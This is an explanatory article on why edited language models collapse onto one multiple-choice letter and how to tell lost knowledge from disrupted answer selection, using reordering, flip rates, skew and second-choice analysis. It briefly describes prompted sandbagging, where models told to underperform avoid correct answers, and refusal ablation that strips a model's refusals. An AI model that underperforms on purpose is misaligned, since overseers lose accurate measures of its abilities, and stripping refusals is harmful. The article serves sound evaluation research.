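# When an edited language model favours one answer letter: telling lost knowledge from disrupted answer selection

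## How a language model picks a letter, and how an edit can disturb it

Researchers use multiple-choice tests to measure much of what a language model knows. The best-known one, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has thousands of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from high-school biology to professional accounting. Developers often run such a test before and after an edit. An edit is a change to a finished model's weights, internal activations or instructions, perhaps to shrink the model or make it forget something dangerous. Sometimes the edited model then gives the same letter for nearly every question, and its score falls to roughly the level of guessing. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) describes a compressed model that answered "A" to 98.6% of the MMLU questions. The edit may have destroyed the model's knowledge,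 but a model can also miss the right letter for other reasons, and understanding them requires knowing how a model picks a letter.

### Reading an answer off the next token

The model receives a question as plain text, in a layout like this one:

```
Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Argon
Answer:
```

It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Suppose that after "Answer:" it gives "B" a probability of 0.45, "A" 0.20, "C" 0.10 and "D" 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over thousands of other tokens. The usual scoring rule looks at the four letters only and takes the most probable. With x for the prompt and p for the model's probabilities:

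answer = argmax p(ℓ | x), where ℓ is A, B, C or D

This rule is the letter readout, which *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) calls the first-token readout. It is the default for MMLU and for the standard evaluation software, according to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). Other readouts include comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, or letting the model write freely and matching its output to an option.

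The letter readout records the most probable of the four letters as the answer, even when the model was about to write something else. In one measurement on two small models, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that the four letters together had only 0.135 and 0.123 of the probability. The most likely continuations were the openings of ordinary sentences.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model chooses the key, which is the letter of the correct option. Random guessing among four options has an average accuracy of 25%, called the chance level. If a model always chooses the same letter, its accuracy is the share of questions with that letter as the key, which is also 25% when the keys are spread evenly across the four letters.

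### Four steps from question to letter

Getting "B" out of the model takes more than a fact about nitrogen. One can divide the work into four steps:

1. Recall: the model retrieves what it has learned about the composition of air.
2. Comparison: it sets the option texts against that information and comes to favour "Nitrogen".
3. Binding: it links the favoured option to the letter beside it.
4. Output: it raises the probability of that letter above the other three.

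The list is an idealisation, but studies of models' internals support much of it, especially the separation of binding from the earlier steps. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, which scored three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla model on MMLU, once by letter and once by answer text. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, reached 68% by letter and 65% by text. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% by letter, which is effectively chance, and 32% by text. So the smaller model had a little of the knowledge, which scoring by letter did not reveal. It also did no better than chance on a synthetic test that required no facts, only finding the option that matched a token named in the question.

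Lieberum and colleagues then looked for the components that select the answer letter in the largest model. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes text through a stack of layers, which update a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token position. Components called attention heads carry information from one position to another. In Chinchilla, heads that the researchers named content gatherers carry information from the text of the correct option to the final position, where the model produces its answer. "Correct letter" heads use that information to find the matching letter and copy it to the output. The researchers tested this with activation patching, in which they inserted internal values from a run on one question into a run on another question with a different correct letter, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. Patching 45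 components together recovered most of the model's accuracy on six subjects that it handled well. The researchers did not examine how the model retrieves the facts, and they marked some links in their diagram as unproven.

Some heads in the same study attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option was correct. An edit that weakened the correct-letter heads but spared these could plausibly push a model towards a single letter. This is a conjecture, since the study made no permanent edits.

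In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested binding separately from knowledge. Their prompts state the answer, for example by saying that corn is yellow before asking what colour corn is. The model only has to give the letter beside "yellow", an ability they call symbol binding, after earlier work by Robinson and Wingate. Every model they tested could write the colour itself without error, so a low score on the lettered version had to come from the format. One model, Olmo 7B, went from near-chance to near-perfect scores on this task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while its checkpoints still did poorly on harder tests. In the instruction-tuned Olmo, a single attention head in layer 24 was mostly responsible for determining the letter, and later layers amplified that choice.

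Because this mechanism is so concentrated, it may be easy to disrupt. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the scores of the four letters were close together early in training. They suggest that this may explain an earlier result by Li and Gao, who greatly reduced GPT-2 models' preference for "A" by changing a single vector in the network. If such a small change can weaken a letter preference, another could plausibly create one.

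The best evidence on the order of the steps comes from a more recent paper, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026). It used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to predict the winning option at different points in the prompt. The letters were then reassigned while the option texts stayed in place, so that an option's position no longer determined its letter. Just after the last option, the probes could recover the winning option's position but not its letter. Close to the answer, the pattern reversed. The models apparently select an option first and look up its letter afterwards. However, transplanting the early signal into another run barely changed the answer, while doing the same at the very last token changed it strongly. A hidden state can therefore contain the right choice without that choice controlling the letter. The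 study covers two fairly small models and one prompt format, and a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may work differently.

A disturbance late in the chain is enough to change the answer. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) took questions that models from four families answered correctly and added a passage arguing for a wrong option. When the answer switched, a few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and the passage redirected their attention. The internal signal jumped from one option to another instead of fading, which is hard to explain by a general loss of factual knowledge. The weights also never changed, and the model answered correctly without the passage.

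### Letter preferences in unedited models

Even unedited language models favour certain answer letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) documents this in 20 models on three benchmarks. On 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. When the researchers moved every correct answer to A, the model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2%. When they moved every correct answer to D, it fell to 41.2%.

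A model that leans towards one answer may be favouring its letter or its place in the list, and in an ordinary prompt the two always go together. Zheng and colleagues separated them by shuffling the letters against the places, and by removing the letters and asking for the option text. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the share of correct answers the model recognised varied across letters, with a spread of 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling reduced the spread only to 5.1, while removing the letters reduced it to 1.0. They concluded that the main cause is a prior over the letter tokens, meaning that the model gives some letters extra probability before it takes the content of the options into account, and they based a correction method on this. Preferences for places also existed, but varied between models.

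Newer results point more to position than to the label. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on Ukrainian legal questions with the question text hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option about 9% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits, and the paper concludes that on its items position matters most and the label second. This test is weaker than shuffling because relabelling keeps the labels in their usual order, so a preference for whichever label normally comes last would persist. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reversed the numbering in lists of many candidates and also found that the order drove the preference. The balance probably differs between models and formats, so it is best to use "letter preference" for a tendency to choose a particular letter or position, whatever option appears there.

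The size of this bias depends heavily on the model. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the correct answer through all four positions on MMLU and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the gap was 15.3 points with a bare question and 56.9 points with five worked examples in the prompt. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 3.6 and 2.2 points, respectively. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the small model's gap to about 5 points in both settings.

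A model can also choose a letter by following a pattern in the prompt's worked examples. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made questions and options from random words and chose the "correct" option at random, so a model relying on content could expect to score no more than 25%. Some models scored above 95% because they picked up the positions of the correct answers in the examples. An edited model's choice of letter can likewise depend on the prompt around the question, so that prompt must stay the same before and after the edit for the comparison to be valid.

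### The edits

Unlearning is further training, or another change to a model, that aims to remove the influence of a target while preserving other capabilities (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). The target may be a set of documents or a field such as pathogen production. Yoon, Jun and No (2026, *Position*) want to reserve the word for a stricter aim, a model roughly indistinguishable from one that never trained on the data, and they argue that much of what is called unlearning is suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise separates methods that only suppress outputs from methods that weaken or erase the stored knowledge, and it puts most gradient-based methods in the first group.

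Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs, without changing the weights. The hidden state h becomes h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average hidden states in two contrasting sets of examples. Such directions can carry information about answer letters. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had a small Llama model write its own questions and steered it to place the correct answer at B instead of A, which worked in over 22% of cases at the best setting. Writing questions differs from answering them, but the result makes it plausible that a vector meant for something else could shift which letter the model picks as a side effect.

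Refusal ablation removes a direction instead of adding one. Researchers find a unit vector r that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, then subtract the component of the hidden state h along r, so that h becomes h − (h·r)r. They either do this while the model runs or build it permanently into the weights. The model then largely stops refusing.

Quantisation and pruning are forms of compression. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Ternary models are an extreme case, in which each weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) found that models lost more of their correct answers as compression became more severe, and that a Llama model collapsed when the pruning method SparseGPT set 70% of its weights to zero.

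### Three explanations for the missing answers

Knowledge loss means that the edited model no longer holds the information that favoured the correct option. Recall fails, so the model lacks the information it needs to compare the options, although binding and output may be intact. This happens in low-bit models. In *Linger and Lose* (2026), ternary models with 50 million parameters retained about 6% of what their 16-bit counterparts stored. Knowledge loss can also produce a run of one letter without any damage to the letter-selection mechanism. If the model finds all four options equally good, a slight preference from before the edit decides every question. For example, if A has a probability of 0.26 and each of the others has slightly less, the answer is always "A" because the readout keeps only the most probable letter. Ok and colleagues found a milder form of this in 41 unedited models.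 Reordering the options changed answers mainly where the two leading options were close in probability, and the changed answers tended towards letters that the model already favoured.

In a selection failure, the model recalls the information but picks a letter that does not reflect it. The failure occurs after recall, typically in binding or output. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla is a natural example. Unedited models also show a gap between what their hidden states contain and what they answer, but the size of the gap depends on the subject. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained linear probes to predict the correct option in two models. The probes beat the models' own answers by about 20 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, but by only 0.2 points on the science and technology part of MMLU. A large gap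 after an edit on factual questions like those in MMLU would therefore be unusual, and a reason to suspect the edit.

The third possibility is avoidance, in which the model uses its information about the correct option to avoid choosing it. Recall succeeds and comparison identifies the right option, but the model then passes a different one on to binding. An instruction to do badly on a test can cause this, and in principle training could too. A model given such an instruction may also do something simpler, which is to favour certain positions in the list. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found this tendency in models told to underperform. A model that chooses a position regardless of which option is there makes no use of the correct answer, so its behaviour is a selection failure, even if the instruction asked for wrong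 answers.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. Quantisation changes weights throughout the network, so it can erase some facts and also weaken the link between options and letters. An unlearned model may have lost the answer to one question and avoid the answer to another. Chinchilla 7B had two of the problems without any edit. It scored 32% by answer text, less than half the largest model's score, and scoring by letter did not reveal even that limited knowledge.

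## Measuring a shift toward one letter

Before asking whether an edited model lost knowledge, one has to establish that its answers moved towards a letter, and how far. The simplest measure is the letter share. For A it is

f(A) = questions answered "A" / all questions

The share of a model's answers that are "A" is hard to interpret without knowing how often A is correct. If the correct option is A in 40% of the questions, a perfect model answers "A" 40% of the time and has no letter preference.

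The edited model's letter shares should also be compared with the unedited model's, because the unedited model already favours some letters. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, then tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, with the correct answers spread evenly over A to J. Training on two-option questions shifted the answers towards A and B. Training on ten-option questions made the letter shares nearly even, and the original models fell in between. If we compared the models trained on ten-option questions only with an even split, we could wrongly conclude that training had not changed their letter shares.

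A share from a finite test also has a sampling error. If the n answers behave like independent draws, the standard error is

SE = √( f(1 − f) / n )

For a true share of 25%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 6.1 points with 50. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) reports a case with 50 questions, in which a system that answers questions about research papers chose A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22. The share of D, 44%, is three standard errors above 25%, but picking out the most extreme letter after seeing the counts overstates the evidence. A chi-square test, which uses all four letters at once, gives 10.5. If the true shares were even, a value at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. Chauhan had no answer key for these questions and assumed that the correct answers were spread roughly evenly across the four letters.

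The original and edited models answer the same n questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Let b be the number of questions on which the answer became "A" and c the number on which it stopped being "A". The share of "A" answers changes by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 80 change to "A" and 30 change from "A", raising the share from 25% to 30%. The standard error of this 5-point rise is 1.0 points, whereas treating the two runs as separate samples would give 2.0.

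### Entropy and divergence

Entropy condenses the letter shares into one number that is high when the answers are spread out:

H = −Σ f(r) log₂ f(r), summed over the letters r

Dividing the entropy by log₂ K, where K is the number of options, gives the normalised entropy, which is 1 for even shares and 0 when every answer is the same letter. Shares of 52%, 16%, 16% and 16% have an entropy of 1.76 bits, or 0.88 after normalising. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, uses normalised entropy to flag answers that may not depend on the questions, as when a model follows an instruction to underperform. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) also converts entropy into an effective number of responses, 2^H, which is 3.4 for the shares above. For the ternary model that answered "A" to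 98.6% of MMLU, the effective number is at most 1.1.

Normalised entropy falls only slightly when a model has a moderate preference for one letter. The llama-30B model that chose A more than twice as often as D still scores 0.97. Entropy also doesn't depend on which letter is preferred. If an edit takes a model from 52% of answers on A to 52% on D, the entropy stays at 0.88.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence does register such a change, because it compares two sets of shares letter by letter. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) applies it to survey answers from models and from people. Here P can stand for the shares before the edit, Q for those after it, and M for their average:

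JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(r) log₂( P(r)/M(r) ) + ½ Σ Q(r) log₂( Q(r)/M(r) )

The result is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares that have no letter in common. Moving from an even split to 52/16/16/16 gives 0.056, and moving the favourite from A to D gives 0.145. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is easier to interpret because it equals the smallest fraction of answers that must change letter to turn one set of shares into the other. It is 27% for the move from an even split.

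Published divergences need checking before they are compared, because they can differ in logarithm base and some software returns the square root of the divergence. With natural logarithms the maximum is log 2, about 0.69, as *Beyond Entropy* (2026) states. An earlier paper by Cacioli, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, seems to report square roots. It gives a divergence of 0.027 and a total variation of 0.025, but the divergence can never exceed the total variation. If the paper's values are square roots, its headline comparison of 0.027 with 0.386 becomes 0.0007 with 0.149. The 0.149 would then be close to the 0.140 that Cacioli later found for the same model under a similar instruction. The correction would also strengthen the paper's point that reordering the options barely changed the model's letter shares.

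### Accuracy by key letter

None of these measures uses the correct answers. To bring them in, one can compute accuracy separately for the questions keyed A, B, C and D. Zheng and colleagues call each of these four figures a recall, and they summarise them by their standard deviation, RStd:

RStd = √( ¼ Σ (A_j − Ā)² )

where A_j is the accuracy on questions keyed j and Ā is the mean of the four. They preferred it to counting letters because an uneven key distorts the counts. In their llama-30B test, the accuracies with every correct answer at A, B, C and D were 68.2%, 54.1%, 50.1% and 41.2%, which gives an RStd of 9.7 points. A model that always answers "A" has recalls of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and an RStd of 43.3.

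RStd is above zero even without a letter preference, because each recall has its own sampling error. With 25 questions per letter and an accuracy of 50%, each recall has a standard error of 10 points, and chance alone produces an RStd of about 8. Questions whose correct answer is A may also be easier than those whose correct answer is D. Moving the correct answer through all the letters, as in the llama-30B test, removes this difference in difficulty because every recall then comes from the same questions.

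The baseline needs to use the same prompt and language as the test of the edited model. Li and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step, the gap between its best and worst key letters was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

### Cyclic reordering and the flip rate

Asking each question in one order only shows which letter the model chose. It does not show whether the model would have stayed with the same option elsewhere in the list. Cyclic reordering tests this by asking the question K times and moving every option down one place each time, with the last option going to the top:

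| Ordering | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Carbon dioxide | Argon |
| 2 | Argon | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Carbon dioxide |
| 3 | Carbon dioxide | Argon | Oxygen | Nitrogen |
| 4 | Nitrogen | Carbon dioxide | Argon | Oxygen |

Each option appears once at each letter, so the answer key is balanced. A model that always picks nitrogen answers B, C, D and A in turn, while one that always answers "A" picks oxygen, argon, carbon dioxide and then nitrogen.

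A question flips if the chosen option, identified by its text, changes in at least one ordering. The flip rate FL is the share of questions that flip, and it can be computed without an answer key. In an example from Ok and colleagues, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered "A" in all four orderings, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three orderings, the letter for "heat" still had 32% to 44% of the probability on the four letters, and A had the rest.

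Using only the four cyclic orderings misses some flips. On the models that Ok and colleagues tested with all 24 orderings, the average flip rate was 47% with the full set and 38% with the cyclic four, although the two sets ranked the results almost identically. Randomness in the output adds flips that have nothing to do with order. GPT-6 Luna gave different answers to 16.8% of questions when it received the same ordering twice, and to 21.0% when the ordering changed. Models that do not answer deterministically therefore need a control that repeats one ordering.

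### Splitting the shift into two factors

Ok and colleagues proved that, under cyclic reordering, the unevenness of the letter shares is exactly the product of two quantities. The proof is short. Pool the answers from all orderings and let f(r) be the share that falls on letter r. A question that does not flip has the same option chosen every time, and that option visits each letter once. Its answers therefore add exactly 1/K to every letter. Let g(r) be the share of the flipping questions' answers that falls on r. Weighting the two groups by their size gives

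f(r) = (1 − FL) · 1/K + FL · g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves

f(r) − 1/K = FL · ( g(r) − 1/K )

Every deviation from an even share is thus FL times the corresponding deviation among the flipping questions, and the same holds for the standard deviations:

SD(f) = FL · SD(g)

The left side is the pooled deviation. SD(g) is the positional skew, which measures how unevenly the answers to the flipping questions are spread across the letters.

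Suppose that 60% of questions flip, and their answers fall 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% on A to D. The other 40% are spread evenly, adding 10 percentage points to each letter. The flipped questions add 42 points to A and 6 to each of the other letters, so the pooled shares are 52%, 16%, 16% and 16%. The skew of the flipped answers is the standard deviation of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, or about 0.26. Multiplying it by 0.6 gives 0.156, which is also the standard deviation of the pooled shares.

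Other models could produce exactly the same shares:

| Flip rate | Flipping answers on A/B/C/D | Skew | Pooled shares | Pooled deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52/16/16/16 | 0.156 | 52/16/16/16 | 0.156 |
| 60% | 70/10/10/10 | 0.260 | 52/16/16/16 | 0.156 |
| 36% | 100/0/0/0 | 0.433 | 52/16/16/16 | 0.156 |

The model in the last row keeps the same option on 64% of the questions and answers "A" to all the others. The model in the first row changes its option on every question. Entropy, divergence and the letter shares cannot distinguish these models.

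RStd computed under cyclic reordering splits in a similar way. Let SC be the share of questions the model answers correctly in every ordering, and h_j its accuracy on the flipping questions when the correct option is at j. Then A_j = SC + FL · h_j, and RStd is FL times the standard deviation of the h_j. If SC is 30% in the 60% example and the model's answers to the flipping questions are unrelated to the correct option, accuracy is 72% when the correct option is at A and 36% when it is elsewhere.

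The identity requires a balanced set of orderings. Ok and colleagues found that with four orderings drawn at random, the pooled deviation typically differed from the product by about a sixth, because stable answers were no longer spread evenly over the letters.

### What the factors show in 41 models

Ok and colleagues measured the flip rate and the skew in 41 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. More accurate models had lower flip rates, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at −0.33.

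The first correlation is partly arithmetic, because every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K orderings, so the flip rate cannot exceed K times the error rate. With four options and an accuracy of 90%, at most 40% of questions can flip. But this limit has no effect when accuracy on four-option questions is 75% or less, and the correlation in that range was still −0.88. It was −0.94 when the researchers measured accuracy on different questions from those used for the flip rate.

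Flips were also more common when the model was uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by the gap between the two most probable letters in the original order. When one question that flipped and one that stayed stable were picked at random, the one that flipped had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every ordering, so the gap is not just a proxy for correctness. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Laya, a model that scores the listed options directly instead of generating a letter. Laya changed its answer on 54% of the questions in the least confident third and 8% in the most confident third.

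The skew instead follows the model's letter prior. Ok and colleagues estimated the prior on 5% of the questions and computed the skew on the rest. Models with a more uneven prior had a larger skew. On four-option benchmarks, the median cosine similarity between the prior and the lean of the flipping answers was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction. When they swapped the prior's letters around, the median was −0.10. As a correction, dividing out the prior mainly lowers the skew, while combining each ordering with its reverse mainly lowers the flip rate.

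This matters when comparing a model before and after an edit, because the edit can move the factors in opposite directions. Ok and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, which were further trained to follow instructions. In about one in six comparisons where both changes were clear, the pooled deviation and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. Usually the post-trained model flipped less often, but its remaining flips were more concentrated on particular letters. Someone looking only at the pooled deviation would have concluded that option order mattered more after training.

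A model can have a low flip rate and still be inaccurate. If an edited model always chose the longest option, reordering the options would never change its choice. Its flip rate would be zero, its pooled letter shares exactly even and its normalised entropy 1, even if its accuracy were at chance. The skew also becomes unreliable when few questions flip, and is undefined when none do. GPT-6.1 Sol flipped on 3.6% of 535 MMLU questions, so its skew would be estimated from about 19 questions. Accuracy and the number of flipping questions are therefore worth reporting with the two factors.

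### Separating the letter from the position

Cyclic reordering moves the options, but "A" always labels the first position. A model that favours the letter A therefore gives the same answers in every ordering as a model that favours the first option, and their flip rates and skews are identical. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that moving the correct answer through the four letters has the same limitation. Chauhan's system has this ambiguity too, because the over-chosen D was always the last option.

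Relabelling the options out of order, as Zheng and colleagues did, breaks this link:

```
B. Oxygen
D. Nitrogen
A. Carbon dioxide
C. Argon
```

On this prompt, a preference for the letter A leads to carbon dioxide and a preference for the first place leads to oxygen. A full test combines each of four label orders, in which each letter takes each place once, with each of the four cyclic orderings of the options. Across the resulting 16 prompts, every combination of letter, place and option occurs exactly once. Counting the answers by letter and again by place shows which set of shares is uneven.

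A test for a shift toward one letter has to change the order of the labels, not just their appearance. Li, Wang and colleagues (*MM-SystemOneBias*, 2026) relabelled the options in questions about images while keeping the options in place. One model, JEV-27B-VL, changed 2.2% of its answers when numbers replaced the letters and 14.3% when the letters ran in reverse. Five general-purpose models changed an average of 21.4% of their answers when the options moved and 14.1% when only the labels changed. The 21.4% figure does not measure the effect of position alone, because each option that moved also received a new letter.

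Whether changing the labels or the order affects more answers may differ between subjects within one model. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) tested LLaMA 2 7B with changes to the labels, to the order and to both. In abstract algebra, 59% of answers changed when the labels changed and 26% when the order changed. In electrical engineering, the figures were 52% and 78%.

Scrambled labels make the prompt unusual, which can lower accuracy. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, Zheng and colleagues measured a drop from 67.2% to 63.9%. The unusual format may lower an edited model's accuracy more than the original's, so the unedited model should be given the same relabelled test. Nowak and colleagues avoid scrambling by replacing every letter with an identical dash. The model then has to answer with the option's text, and any remaining preference for a position in the list cannot come from the letters.

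## Why letter counts and accuracy cannot show whether knowledge is lost

Suppose an edited model answers "A" far more often than before and its accuracy has fallen. To see how the two changes could be connected, assume that a test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With K options per question, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/K

A model that knows 40% of the answers to a four-option test should therefore score 55%, of which 15 points are luck.

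A letter preference need not change this score. Let q(r) be the share of guesses that fall on letter r. If the correct answers to the unknown questions are spread evenly over the letters, a fraction 1/K of these questions has its key at r, and the model guesses right on a share q(r) of them. Its overall success rate on guesses is

Σ (1/K) · q(r) = 1/K

because the q(r) add up to 1. The model can spread its guesses evenly or answer "A" every time, and it still scores 55%. Only the accuracy by key letter changes. A model that always guesses "A" gets 100% of the questions keyed A and 40% of the others. The balance has to hold among the unknown questions in particular. If 40% of those were keyed A, always guessing "A" would raise the score to 64%.

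So a preference that affects only guesses cannot explain a drop in accuracy on a balanced test. Under this model, accuracy falls only if k falls or if the preference overrides answers that the model knows. Let s be the share of known answers that it overrides, spread evenly over the key letters. Then

accuracy = k(1 − s) + (1 − k(1 − s))/K

Here k and s appear only in the product k(1 − s). We can infer from a score that the product fell, but not whether the model knows less or the preference overrides its knowledge more often. For example, the ternary model answered "A" to 98.6% of MMLU questions, so its product is at most about 2% if the answer key is balanced. The model may know 2% of the answers, or it may know 60% and still give "A" on nearly all of those questions.

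### The correction for guessing

Educational testers tried early on to recover k from a score. A blind guesser gets one answer right for every K − 1 wrong, so W wrong answers suggest W/(K − 1) lucky ones. Subtracting these from the number right, R, gives

corrected score = R − W/(K − 1)

Skipped questions count as neither right nor wrong. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, 2023) traces the true-false version, R − W, to McCall in 1920 and the general formula to Holzinger in 1924. *Formulas for Scoring Tests in Which the Maximum Amount of Chance Is Determined* (Miller, 1925) derived an equivalent rule and applied it to the Army Alpha, an American military intelligence examination. Guessing at random on three of its subtests earned about 25 points, enough for a C−, which the army gave for 25 to 44 points. On one four-option subtest, a candidate with 9 right answers and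 27 wrong ones scored 9 points under the official rules but would score 0 under Miller's formula.

The correction later became familiar through the SAT, the American college admission test, which deducted points for wrong answers until the College Board redesigned the test.

For language models the correction is only a change of scale. The letter readout always returns one of the letters, so a model never skips a question, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Every answer that is not right is then wrong, and the corrected score as a share of all questions becomes

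(accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Correcting accuracy for guessing can help when comparing tests with different numbers of options, but it adds no information beyond the accuracy itself. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, makes the same point about human examinees who answer every question.

The result equals k only if the test-taker either knows each answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible". People often know something about a question without knowing the answer. In one of Frary's examples, an examinee does not know any of 15 four-option answers but can rule out one wrong option each time. Guessing among the other three yields 5 right answers on average and a corrected score of 1⅔, where the know-or-guess model predicts 0. *The effect of misinformation,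 partial information, and guessing on expected multiple-choice test* (1980) shows that false beliefs, by contrast, always lower the expected score below that of complete ignorance.

*Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (Freeman, 1952) lists "positional response tendencies" among the things that weaken the mathematical model behind the correction. On a balanced test, these tendencies do not distort the correction if they affect only guesses. If they also override known answers, the correction estimates k(1 − s), which understates what the test-taker knows.

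### Two models with the same results

Imagine a model that knows 80% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses evenly on the rest, for an accuracy of 85%. After an edit it scores 55% and answers "A" to 70% of the questions. At least two different models would fit these figures:

- Model 1 knows 40% of the answers and says "A" whenever it does not know.
- Model 2 still knows 80%. It also says "A" whenever it does not know, and on half of the questions that it does know.

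In a hypothetical test of 400 questions, each of the letters A to D is the correct answer to 100. Both models answer "A" to every question keyed A, so they get all of those right. For each of the other three letters, Model 1 has the knowledge to answer 40 of the 100 questions. It answers those 40 correctly and answers "A" to the other 60. Model 2 has the knowledge to answer 80 of the 100, but it answers only 40 of them correctly. It answers "A" to the other 40 and to the 20 it lacks the knowledge to answer.

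| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers known | 160 (40%) | 320 (80%) |
| Right on questions keyed A | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Right on questions keyed B, C or D | 120 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Answers on A/B/C/D | 70/10/10/10% | 70/10/10/10% |
| Corrected score | 160 (40%) | 160 (40%) |

The edit destroyed half of Model 1's knowledge and none of Model 2's, which matters a great deal if the edit was meant to remove dangerous information. But both models have the same letter shares and the same accuracy for every key letter, so their entropy, divergence and RStd also match. The correction for guessing gives 40% for both, which is right for Model 1 but half the true figure for Model 2.

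Reordering the options may not help either. If the preference overrides each model's answers to the same questions in every ordering, each model picks the option it would otherwise choose on 40% of the questions and answers "A" to the other 60%, wherever the correct option is placed. Both then have a flip rate of 60% and a skew of 0.433. This is plausible because a preference that adds a fixed amount to the score of "A" would override weakly favoured answers in all orderings and strongly favoured ones in none.

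The two models can be distinguished if the overrides vary between orderings. If Model 2 has an independent 50% chance of giving "A" each time it sees a question it knows, a known answer is stable only when no override occurs in the three orderings where the correct option is not at A, which happens one time in eight. Model 2's flip rate then rises to 90%, while Model 1's stays at 60%. Many of Model 2's questions also show a mixed pattern. For example, it may choose the correct option at B and D but answer "A" when that option is at C. Model 1 never produces this pattern, so finding it is evidence of surviving knowledge. Its absence doesn't show that knowledge is lost, because the overrides may be consistent across orderings.

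### Looking at the second choice

The letter readout keeps the most probable letter and discards the order of the other three. That order can distinguish the two models on the questions they wrongly answer with "A". In the example, each model has 180 such questions.

Model 1 retains none of these 180 answers. If it ranks the letters other than "A" in an order unrelated to the answer key, the correct letter comes second on a third of the questions, or 60. Model 2 retains 120 of the 180 answers. If a retained answer always ranks directly behind the "A" that overrides it, the correct letter comes second on all 120 of those questions and on a third of the other 60. The total is 140 out of 180, or 78%, against 33% for Model 1. With 180 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the difference is easy to detect.

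One can also work backwards from the observed rate. If the correct letter is second in a share r of these cases, the share of them that the model knew is

(r − 1/(K − 1)) / (1 − 1/(K − 1))

This is again the correction for guessing, applied to the K − 1 remaining letters. For Model 2 it gives 67%, or 120 questions. Adding the 120 questions the model answered correctly recovers its 80% level of knowledge on questions keyed B, C or D.

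Perception researchers have used second choices in the same way, to test whether people who miss a faint signal have perceived nothing. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, five people chose which of three intervals contained a touch stimulus and also named a second choice. Their first choice was right 78% of the time. When it was wrong, their second was right 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two remaining intervals. So they still had some information about the stimulus when their first choice was wrong.

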